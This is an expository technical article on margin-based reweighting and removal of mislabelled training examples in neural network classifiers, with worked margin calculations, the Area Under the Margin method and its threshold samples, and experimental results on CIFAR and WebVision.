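# Margin-based sample reweighting for neural networks trained on mislabelled data

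## Wrong labels, logits and example weights

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a photograph "bird" or "dog". Engineers usually build one by giving a neural network many labelled training examples and adjusting the network's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Some of those labels are wrong. A large network will eventually fit the wrong labels too, and it then does worse on new inputs. One remedy is to keep the labels but weight each example, giving less weight to those whose labels look wrong. Margin-based methods assess each label using the margin, which is the network's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The labelled class is the class given by the label, even if the label is wrong.

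### Where wrong labels come from

Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so most large datasets use cheaper sources, traditionally crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers make mistakes because they hurry, misread images, or lack the knowledge to tell similar breeds apart. The noise rate is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real-world datasets.

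Web scraping can supply labels without annotators. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, downloaded 2.4 million images from Google and Flickr and used the search query as the label. A search for "crane" returns both birds and machines, so they lengthened some queries to keep such classes apart. They then had three Mechanical Turk workers check each of 200,000 images, 200 per class. About 20% of the images got no votes for their label, and only 66% got two or three. Error rates varied widely between classes, with 199 of the "tractor" images passing the check but only 24 of the "lighter" images.

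Language models are the newest source of wrong labels. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-70b labelled a dataset of semantic relations without any worked examples and got about half of the labels wrong. A smaller model trained on such labels inherits the errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) studies how to find names of people, places and organisations in text. On one dataset, prompting a language model directly gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 66.2. A small model scored 65.5 after training on the language model's labels and 82.0 after training on clean ones.

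### Symmetric, asymmetric and human label noise

To test a remedy, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they often take a fairly clean dataset and corrupt it on purpose. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, a cat keeps its label with probability 0.8 and becomes a dog, a ship or any other given class with probability 0.2/9, or about 0.022. (The bookkeeping varies between papers. Some experimenters draw the replacement from all ten classes, the right one included, and then "20% corruption" means a noise rate of 18%.)

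Under asymmetric noise, the wrong labels go to particular classes. A cat may be labelled "dog", but hardly ever "ship". In the strictest version, every mislabelled cat is labelled "dog". This is harder to learn from than symmetric noise because the errors are concentrated in one class. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, symmetric noise leaves 60% of cats labelled "cat" and puts about 4.4% in each wrong class, so the correct label is still by far the most common. If all the errors go to "dog", the split is 60 to 40, and at a noise rate of 50% the two labels are equally common.

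Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared symmetric and confusable label errors in a text classifier with 2,818 training rows that a language model had written and labelled. Flipping 20% of the labels symmetrically lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while flipping the same share to the option that the classifier most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs, so the exact ratio means little. The confusable errors were also concentrated on one option, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of confusability from that of concentration.

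Human label noise depends on what each example looks like. Several workers may mistake a blurred cat with its back to the camera for a dog, while almost nobody mislabels a sharp portrait of a cat. The errors concentrate on ambiguous pictures, which an average cat-to-dog error rate doesn't show. Language models' labelling errors seem closer to this pattern than to symmetric noise. Ye and colleagues found that the errors followed relations between the classes, and that three different models made similar ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns of systematic errors, such as a model consistently misclassifying certain topics. Success against symmetric noise is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle real label noise.

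### From logits to the margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the labelled class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

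The margin skips the probabilities and works on the logits. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define it as

margin = logit of the labelled class − largest logit among the other classes.

A positive margin means that the network's prediction agrees with the label, and a negative one that it disagrees. (Pleiss and colleagues go on to average the margin over epochs, that is, passes through the training set; another variant, the soft margin, takes all the other logits into account instead of only the largest.)

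In this example, a network with three classes classifies a photograph of a bird. The last two rows of the table give the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy, the gradient for a class is its predicted probability, minus one if it is the labelled class.

| | Bird | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential of the logit | 20.09 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Softmax probability | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
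| Gradient if the label is "bird" | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Gradient if the label is "dog" | 0.844 | −0.886 | 0.042 |

With the right label, the loss is −ln 0.844 = 0.17 and the margin is 3 − 1 = 2. With the label "dog", the loss is −ln 0.114 = 2.17 and the margin is 1 − 3 = −2. The picture, the network and the logits are the same in both cases.

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The correct label raises the bird logit a little. The wrong label raises the dog logit and lowers the bird logit, with a gradient about six times as long. So once a network has begun to learn what birds look like, a mislabelled bird has far more influence on the next step of unweighted training than a correctly labelled one, when it should have less.

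### Memorisation

Memorisation means fitting a wrong label by learning features specific to that example. If a single picture of a bird is labelled "dog", the network has to fit the label using details of that picture, such as a particular branch in the background, because the features that real dogs share won't produce that answer. Those details are useless or harmful for classifying other pictures.

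Large networks can fit wrong labels across an entire dataset. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in the image dataset CIFAR-10 with a random one. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20%, although they had not retuned the settings. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but its test error rose as corruption increased.

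Capacity explains why this is possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. The construction is simple:

1. Project the examples onto a direction along which all n of them land at different points, and sort them. The direction takes d parameters.
2. Give each example a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below its point. The first unit then responds to every example, the second to all but the first, and so on. The thresholds take n parameters.
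3. Set the output coefficients in order. Each one makes the next example come out right and leaves the earlier examples untouched. This takes another n.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, the network in the proof has about 103,000 parameters. The Inception network had 1.6 million. The proof shows only that a perfect fit exists, so experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds one.

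Standard defences against overfitting do not fully protect a network from wrong labels. Song and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, using data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation together, and its test accuracy was still significantly lower than that of a network trained on clean labels. Fitting single examples is also sometimes useful. A correctly labelled photograph of a very rare breed may be one of only a few that the network can learn from, and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work in which high test accuracy required memorisation.

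Reweighting is possible because networks learn shared patterns first and memorise later, so for a while their scores carry information about which labels are wrong. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, many examples were classified correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, while on noise the examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. The researchers conjectured that the easy examples fit simple patterns that the network learns within the first epoch.

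### What a weight does

Let ℓ(i) be the loss on example i and w(i) its weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weighted training loss over n examples is

L = [w(1)ℓ(1) + w(2)ℓ(2) + … + w(n)ℓ(n)] / n.

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. As long as training treats the weight as a constant within each step, the weight multiplies the example's gradient. For the bird with the label "dog", a weight of 1 leaves the gradient at (0.844, −0.886, 0.042), and a weight of 0.5 halves it to (0.422, −0.443, 0.021). A weight of 0 makes the gradient zero, so the label has no effect on that step. The network can still compute the example's margin, so a method that keeps updating its weights can later give the example a positive weight again.

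A weight of 0.5 halves a mislabelled example's gradient but doesn't change its direction, so the example still moves the network towards the wrong label at each step. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights affect deep networks early in training, but that the effect fades over the epochs if the network can classify every training example as labelled. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later proposed a theory of why the effect fades, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach when many would fit the data.

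An earlier proof that reweighting may bring no improvement over ordinary training assumes that every weight settles above zero, so it does not cover weights that reach zero, as Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*. They analysed a scheme that learns the weights using a small set of trusted labels. In their model of very wide networks, the weights of mislabelled examples drop to exactly zero early in training and stay there for a while. Late in training they can rise again, and the network may start to overfit the noise. A moderately low weight therefore mostly delays overfitting, and whether the delay is long enough depends on when training stops.

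### Reweighting, removal and correction

Removing examples is the special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1, apart from a difference in scale. If a method flags 32 examples in a batch of 128, a weighted loss still divides by 128, while a method that drops the examples usually divides by the remaining 96. Dropping them therefore gives a step in the same direction that is a third longer.

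Some methods remove examples permanently. Pleiss and colleagues train a network to find suspicious examples, delete them and train again from scratch. On a 50-class part of WebVision they deleted 17.8% of the images, and the test error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead decide during training which words to leave out of the loss. On a biomedical dataset, ordinary training gave an average F1 of 69.6. Applying a single exclusion rule to every word where the network and the label disagreed lowered it to 64.4. Restricting exclusion to words that were labelled as non-names but that the network predicted to be names raised it to 70.7. The main argument for weights between 0 and 1 is that a weight of 0 discards the information in a correct label as completely as it removes the harm from a wrong one.

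Correction replaces the label. In label refurbishment, as Song and colleagues call it, the new target mixes a share α of the given label with a share 1 − α of the network's own prediction. With α = 0.25, if the network predicts "bird" with probability 1, the bird labelled "dog" gets the target 0.75 bird and 0.25 dog. Reweighting can shrink a gradient but cannot reverse it, whereas correction can train the network to classify a mislabelled bird as a bird. However, a wrong correction trains the network on its own mistake, and such mistakes accumulate, especially when there are many classes or many wrong labels.

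### The test datasets

Four image collections come up again and again in experiments on these methods:

- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cat, dog and ship. The images are tiny, 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers usually add the label noise themselves.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class.
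- **CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N** contain the same training images with labels from Mechanical Turk workers. The original labels serve as the truth, so the human errors are known one by one.
- **WebVision** is the collection of 2.4 million web images in 1,000 classes described above. Many experiments use only the first 50 classes, about 100,000 images. Nobody has checked the training labels, so a method can show a better test accuracy there but not that it gave low weights to the right examples.

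## Why mislabelled examples have smaller margins

### Two opposing effects on the logits

Training on a picture of a bird labelled "dog" raises that picture's dog logit and lowers its bird logit. Training on correctly labelled birds has the opposite effect, because it raises the bird logit for any picture with similar features, such as feathers, beaks and wings, including the mislabelled one. As long as the other birds have the larger effect, the bird logit stays above the dog logit and the mislabelled picture has a negative margin. A correctly labelled bird has no such conflict, because its own gradient and those of similar pictures raise the same logit. Pleiss and colleagues averaged the logits of 50 mislabelled "dogs" from CIFAR-10 and found that the dog logit was far below the bird logit for most of training.

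Correctly labelled birds outweigh a mislabelled one because there are more of them. For the earlier bird with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the gradient on the dog logit is −0.886 if the label is "dog" and 0.114 if it is "bird". At these logits, about eight correctly labelled birds balance one mislabelled bird, and most datasets have far more than eight for each mislabelled one.

To see how the margins develop, suppose a model with only two classes, "bird" and "dog", is trained on ten pictures of birds, nine labelled "bird" and one labelled "dog". Each picture has one feature that all ten share and one unique to it. The model's score for a picture is its bird logit minus its dog logit, which equals the sum of the weights of the picture's two features. The margin is the score if the label is "bird", and minus the score if the label is "dog". With cross-entropy, each example's gradient on each of its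 two weights has size 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 while all the weights are zero.

On the first step, with a learning rate of 0.1, nine examples raise the shared weight and one lowers it, so it rises by 0.1 × (9 × 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.4. Each picture's own weight moves by only 0.05, in the direction of its label. A correctly labelled bird now has a margin of 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the mislabelled bird has one of 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.35. Further steps give these values:

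| Step | Margin, correct label | Margin, wrong label | Gradient size, correct label | Gradient size, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.71 | −0.96 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.29 | −0.57 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 34 | 2.61 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The mislabelled bird's margin falls for eight steps and then climbs. By step 8 the model fits the labels of the nine correctly labelled birds fairly well and their gradients have shrunk, while the mislabelled bird's gradient has grown. The weight on a feature that only the mislabelled picture has keeps moving towards "dog", and at step 34 the model classifies the picture as a dog. The model has memorised the label, since the fit depends on that feature.

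### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this adding-up of gradients is the reason neural networks generalise at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Similar examples have similar gradients.
2. The overall gradient is the sum of the examples' gradients, so it is large in directions that many examples share and small in directions that help only one.
3. Parameters change in proportion to the gradient, so they change fastest in the shared directions.
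4. Training therefore favours changes that lower the loss on many examples at once.

A small gradient step reduces the loss more when the examples' gradients point in similar directions, because the reduction is proportional to the squared length of the summed gradient. If 100 examples have gradients of length 1, the squared length of the sum is 100 when the gradients are at right angles to one another and 10,000 when they all point the same way. The gradients of correctly labelled birds are closer to pointing the same way, while those of birds with random wrong labels are closer to being at right angles, because they raise different logits, such as dog, ship or frog.

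Chatterjee tested the idea on the MNIST handwritten digits by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 60,000 training examples. A network with one hidden layer eventually fitted every label in every version, but it learned the correct labels faster. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled examples at first accounted for most of the fall in the loss. Once the network had fitted them, the mislabelled examples accounted for most of it. With 75% shuffled, the mislabelled examples contributed more throughout because there were so many of them.

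Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, found the same order on ImageNet with random labels on half of the images. The gradients of correctly labelled images agreed more with one another, and a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) learned those images much faster. To test whether this agreement causes the faster learning, they trained on a version of ImageNet with random pixels in place of half the images, using the median of each gradient component across three small batches instead of the average. The median discards a change that only one batch supports. The network reached 100% training accuracy with ordinary averaging, but with the median it learned the real images well and did not learn the random ones. This experiment corrupted images instead of labels, so it supports the explanation for wrong labels only indirectly.

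In another experiment, they trained a network on one ImageNet example at a time. Easy examples, which networks usually learn early, took about as many steps to learn as those networks usually learn late. The network learned the easy examples faster only when it trained on enough of them together. So early in training, an example's margin largely reflects how many similar examples have the same label.

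The usual order can also reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, with wrong answers for part of the training set. At first the networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat faster than the right ones. The task may be part of the reason. Two sums with the same answer, such as 3 + 5 and 110 + 11, have no inputs in common, so fitting one correct example hardly helps the network fit another until it has found the rule. But Liu and Lu saw the same early order on MNIST, where digits of the same class look alike. They point out that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a right one, as it does for the mislabelled bird. They saw the reversal with full-batch training, which computes every step from the whole training set, whereas image classifiers normally train on small batches. The reversal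 is therefore a more serious problem for the theory than for everyday use of the margin.

Liu and Lu trained networks on addition with 80% of the answers wrong, then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The reduced network reached almost perfect test accuracy, so the full network had learned the rule for addition, although memorised answers masked it in the outputs. A network can therefore have a positive margin on a wrong label and still have learned the true pattern, which a method that uses only the logits cannot detect.

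### A model with two stages

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that in a simplified setting, a gap between correctly and wrongly labelled examples opens and later closes. Each input has two parts. One is a fixed pattern, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the other is random numbers unrelated to the class. Each label is flipped with a probability below one half. A two-layer convolutional network learns from these examples by gradient descent.

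The analysis tracks two quantities. The shared part, S, is how strongly the network's weights have aligned with the class pattern. The individual part, R, is how strongly they have aligned with the random numbers of one particular example. Up to a small error, the margins are

correct label: margin = S + R,

wrong label: margin = R − S.

The ten birds follow the same formulas, with the shared weight as S and the picture's own weight as R. In the first stage, S grows larger than every example's R. By the end of that stage, all correctly labelled examples have margins of at least zero, and mislabelled ones have margins of at most zero. With two classes, a margin of zero means a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a single cut-off on the loss separates the two groups perfectly.

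In the second stage the loss keeps falling. The network has to fit wrong labels as well for the total loss to approach zero, and R comes to exceed S for some of the mislabelled examples, which make up a fixed fraction of the data and now have positive margins. Han and colleagues also proved that the test error is then at least half the smaller flip probability, on test inputs that reuse random parts from the training set with fresh noise added. Without flipped labels, the same network fits every training example and its test error stays low.

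They then trained a VGG network, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped, then climbed to 100%. They also used a tool that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. It highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but details scattered across the background at epochs 81 and 121.

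The perfect separation depends on the theory's assumptions. Every aeroplane has the same pattern at the same strength, so the network has no unusual aeroplanes to learn late. The theory also assumes that labels are flipped at random, whereas human annotators mislabel some pictures far more often than others. It does not give a usable formula for when the first stage ends on a real dataset. Han and colleagues suggest watching the accuracy on validation data, which is kept out of training and used to check progress.

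### How large the gap should be

We can calculate the size of the gap for a network that relies only on features that all birds share and so gives every bird the same probabilities. Suppose N(k) of the N birds have label k, and the network predicts that label with probability p(k). Each bird's gradient on logit k is p(k) − 1 if its label is k, and p(k) otherwise. These gradients sum to N × p(k) − N(k), so they cancel when p(k) equals N(k)/N, the share of birds with label k.

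Such a network is calibrated to the labels it was given. Calibration normally means that a classifier's confidence in a class matches how often that class is right, as Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. Here, the confidence matches how often the class is the given label, whether or not that label is correct.

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the label frequencies give the margin. In the earlier example with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, 60% of birds are labelled correctly and about 4.4% are given each wrong label. A correctly labelled bird then has a margin of ln(0.6/0.044) = ln 13.5 = 2.6, and a mislabelled one has a margin of −2.6. If all the mislabelled birds are labelled "dog", the two margins are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 and −0.4.

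The table gives the margin of a correctly labelled example at other noise rates. A mislabelled example has the same margin with the opposite sign.

| Noise rate | Symmetric, 10 classes | Symmetric, 100 classes | All errors to one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 | −1.4 |

At 40% noise, the margins of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples are 5.2 apart with symmetric errors in ten classes, but only 0.8 apart when all the errors go to one class. A fluctuation of half a unit is enough to give a correctly labelled example a negative margin in the second case, but hardly matters in the first. More classes widen the gap under symmetric noise, because the same number of errors is spread over more wrong labels.

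The difference in margin between mislabelled and correctly labelled examples reverses sign when the correct label is no longer the most common one. With symmetric noise in ten classes, this happens at a noise rate of 90%. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested the extreme case by replacing every MNIST label with a random wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network can only be wrong that often if it recognises the digits and has learned to avoid the correct label, because no training image had its correct label.

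With human label noise, label frequencies differ from picture to picture. If half of the annotators would label a certain kind of blurred cat a dog, a calibrated network gives such pictures a margin of about zero, whichever label they have. If most similar pictures share the same wrong label, that label has a positive margin from early in training, so these pictures are mislabelled easy examples.

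Real networks are not calibrated, and their calibration errors can differ between classes. Chibane and colleagues built a toy dataset with 90% of the examples in one class, 10% in the other and five wrong labels in each. The ten examples with the lowest confidence in their given label all belonged to the small class, although half of the wrong labels were in the large one. After they calibrated the network, the lowest ten included examples from both classes. On 19 text and tabular datasets, calibration generally improved the detection of wrong labels, which they measured by training a classifier on the filtered data. Since a network can be less confident in an example because its class is small, a single cut-off for all classes can discard correctly labelled examples of a rare class.

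### How the signal fades

At the start of training, the network has not yet learned what the classes look like, so the margins carry little information. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that the network is about equally uncertain about correctly labelled and mislabelled images at this point. It also found that, later in training, the network's predictions keep matching the labels of most easy, correctly labelled examples and keep contradicting the labels of most mislabelled ones. For hard, correctly labelled examples, the predictions switch between matching and contradicting the label.

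Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, measured how long the useful period lasts. They trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, with 20% symmetric noise, and repeated the run ten times. At each epoch they recorded the test accuracy and the memorisation ratio, which is the fraction of mislabelled examples that the network classifies as labelled. In terms of margins, it is the fraction of mislabelled examples with a positive margin. They distinguished three phases:

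- **Learning phase, epochs 1–20.** Test accuracy rises and the memorisation ratio falls, as the network learns what cats and dogs look like.
- **Apex phase, epochs 20–40.** Test accuracy stops improving. The memorisation ratio stays near its minimum for about ten epochs and then begins to rise.
- **Memorisation phase, epochs 40–100.** The network fits more and more of the wrong labels, and test accuracy falls.

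As in the ten-bird calculation, correctly labelled examples have small gradients once the network fits them, so mislabelled examples contribute a growing share of each update. By the end of training, average test accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 83.6% for a loss function designed for noisy labels. The margin is most informative around the start of the apex phase, when the network has learned the classes but has memorised few wrong labels.

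The epoch numbers apply to this dataset and training schedule. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes with 40% asymmetric noise, Lin and Bradic found that the memorisation ratio was lowest between epochs 30 and 40.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how many wrong labels a network memorises. Engineers usually start with a large learning rate and reduce it later, which improves final accuracy on clean data. When Lin and Bradic reduced it at epoch 75, the network memorised many more wrong labels. Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, looked at the losses of individual examples in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with 20% and 40% uniform label noise. At both noise rates, while the learning rate stayed near 0.1, the losses of correctly labelled examples fell and those of mislabelled ones hardly changed. They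 note that networks start to fit wrong labels when the learning rate drops further.

It is still uncertain why a large learning rate has this effect. Song and colleagues cite the argument that training on random batches perturbs the parameters, more strongly when steps are large and batches are small. Training can then settle only on solutions that tolerate changes in the parameters, and the fit to a single odd example probably does not. But a high rate only delays memorisation. In the MNIST experiment with shuffled labels, Chatterjee kept the rate at 0.1 throughout, and the network still eventually fitted every wrong label.

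### Area Under the Margin

The method of Pleiss and colleagues uses the period before the first drop in the learning rate. They average each example's margin over the epochs and call the result the Area Under the Margin (AUM):

AUM = [margin at epoch 1 + margin at epoch 2 + … + margin at epoch T] / T,

where T is the number of epochs up to the stopping point. A low AUM suggests a wrong label.

Averaging helps because the margin at any single epoch is noisy. When Pleiss and colleagues followed one correctly labelled and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 example, the two margins crossed several times, but the running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. Pleiss and colleagues also ranked the same training examples with six networks of different designs and depths. The AUM rankings of any two networks had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98, while they reported correlations of roughly 0.75 for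 single-epoch margins. An average also keeps some of the early evidence after the network has memorised an example. In the ten-bird calculation, the mislabelled bird has a positive margin at step 34, but its average over the 34 steps is −0.56.

A cut-off of zero does not work on every dataset. With 40% symmetric noise, AUMs on CIFAR-10 ranged from about −4 to 2, and most of the negative ones belonged to mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-100 they ranged from about −7 to 5, and up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had a negative AUM, although a calibrated network would give those examples a margin of 5.0. The datasets probably differ because CIFAR-100 has few images per class. Pleiss and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, so each class had only about 270 correctly labelled ones, and the AUM average includes all the epochs in which the network was still learning to recognise them.

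To find a cut-off without trusted labels, they add examples that are certain to be mislabelled. These threshold samples are ordinary training images with the label of an invented class. Nothing in the images corresponds to that class, so the network can fit the label only by memorising it. Giving the images random labels from the real classes would be less reliable, because some already have a wrong label and might receive the right one by accident. For a training set of N examples in c classes, the procedure is:

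1. Pick N/(c + 1) examples at random and change their label to class c + 1. With 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090 images, which makes the invented class as large as an average real one.
2. Add an output for the new class and train the network until just before the first drop in the learning rate, recording every margin.
3. Compute all the AUMs and find the 99th percentile of those of the threshold samples, the value that 99% of them do not exceed.
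4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Train a second network with different threshold samples, in order to judge the examples that served as threshold samples in the first run.
6. Remove the flagged examples and train a new network on the rest.

On CIFAR the full schedule has 300 epochs and the learning rate first drops at epoch 150, so the two detection runs together take about as much computation as one normal run. Pleiss and colleagues also reduced the batch size from 256 to 64 in these runs. They found that the extra randomness reduced memorisation and made the AUM more informative.

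The calibrated-margin calculation shows why the invented class gives a sensible cut-off. With ten real classes, one bird in eleven is a threshold sample, so a calibrated network gives the invented class a probability of 1/11 for every bird. At 40% symmetric noise, it gives "bird" a probability of 10/11 × 0.6. A threshold sample then has a margin of ln(1/6) = −1.8, which lies between the −2.6 of a mislabelled bird and the 2.6 of a correctly labelled one. The order is the same at every symmetric noise rate below 90%. The order changes at 40% noise if all the mislabelled birds are given the same wrong label, because their margin is then −0.4, which is higher than that of the threshold samples.

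Before publication, one reviewer of the paper by Pleiss and colleagues asked whether mislabelled examples have smaller margins in general or only in cases like the dogs in the illustration. The same reviewer noted that the invented class has no genuine members, which could bias its logit. Another reviewer rejected the suggestion that non-uniform noise is uncommon in practice, citing Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs from the web.

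### Results in 2020 and since

Pleiss and colleagues first measured how well the method finds wrong labels. Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that really are mislabelled, and recall is the fraction of mislabelled examples that the method flags. With symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), precision and recall were both at least 90% at high noise rates. The hardest cases were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with little noise. When wrong labels are rare, even a small share of correctly labelled examples below the cut-off lowers precision noticeably.

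They then removed the flagged examples and trained a ResNet-32, a small image network, on the rest. The table compares its test error (in per cent) with the errors of a network trained in the ordinary way on all the examples and an oracle trained only on the correctly labelled ones.

| Dataset and symmetric noise rate | Ordinary training | AUM removal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 25.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
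| CIFAR-10, 40% | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 63.3 | 17.9 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 83.4 | 45.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 50.4 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 76.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 91.8 | 68.3 | 55.1 |

Ordinary training looks especially bad here because it ran to the last epoch, after the network had memorised most of the wrong labels. The oracle is a stronger baseline. AUM removal comes close to it at 20% noise but falls far behind at 80%, where the calibrated margins in ten classes are only 0.8 on either side of zero. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, AUM removal beats the oracle by a point. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it also removed ambiguous or mislabelled images already in the original dataset, which the oracle kept.

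Their results without added noise fit that suggestion. On the original CIFAR-100, the method removed 13% of the images, and the test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. Removing images at random always raised the error. When they removed images in order of AUM, the error was lowest when they had removed about as many as the 99th percentile indicated. On ImageNet, the method removed 2.7% of the images, and the error rose only from 24.2% to 24.4%. On the full Clothing1M dataset, the error fell from 33.5% to 29.6%. The exact percentile mattered little. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, the error was 39% with the 99th percentile and 41% with the 90th.

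Researchers still use AUM with threshold samples, which *DynClean* (2025) applies to automatically generated labels for names in text. The error rates in the table come from small networks from 2020, and much lower rates are now possible. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, had an average test accuracy of 90.6% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. Retraining without the flagged examples raised it to 98.1%, while removing the same number at random left it at 90.7%. At 60% noise, removing flagged examples raised accuracy from 48.1% to 94.7%, compared with 82.1% for AUM removal in 2020. The two studies used different networks as well as different detection methods, so better detection does not explain the whole gain. On the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, removal raised accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%.

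## Weight functions already contained in the loss

AUM removal needs two detection runs before the final training. Changing the loss function takes less compute, because a suitable loss weights examples by their margins during a single run. Even cross-entropy weights examples this way, although it gives more weight to the wrong ones. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) shows how to find the weight in any loss that depends only on the probability of the labelled class.

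### The soft margin

The soft margin compares the logit of the labelled class with all the other logits together, instead of only the largest:

soft margin = logit of the labelled class − ln(sum of the exponentials of all other logits).

For the bird with logits 3, 1 and 0, the soft margin is 3 − ln(2.72 + 1.00) = 1.69 if the label is "bird" and 1 − ln(20.09 + 1.00) = −2.05 if it is "dog". The corresponding margins are 2 and −2. The soft margin is never larger than the margin, and with k classes it is smaller by at most ln(k − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100. The soft margin can therefore be negative even when the network predicts the labelled class. For example, if the labelled class has probability 0.4 and each of the nine other classes has 0.067, the soft margin is −0.4 but the margin is 1.8.

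Let Δ be the soft margin and p the probability of the labelled class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the labelled logit gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

This is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when Δ is zero. Since p depends on the logits only through Δ, any loss that is a function of p is also a function of the soft margin.

### Splitting the gradient into a direction and a weight

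By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss ℓ(p) with respect to the logits is a product of three factors:

1. The slope of the loss, ℓ′(p).
2. The rate at which p changes with the soft margin, p(1 − p).
3. The rate at which the soft margin changes with each logit. This is 1 for the labelled class and −p(j)/(1 − p) for any other class j.

The third factor is the same for every such loss, and its absolute values always add up to 2. It sets the direction in which training moves the logits. The first two factors multiply to a single number, which sets the size of the move. With its sign reversed, this number is the weight:

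w = −ℓ′(p) × p(1 − p).

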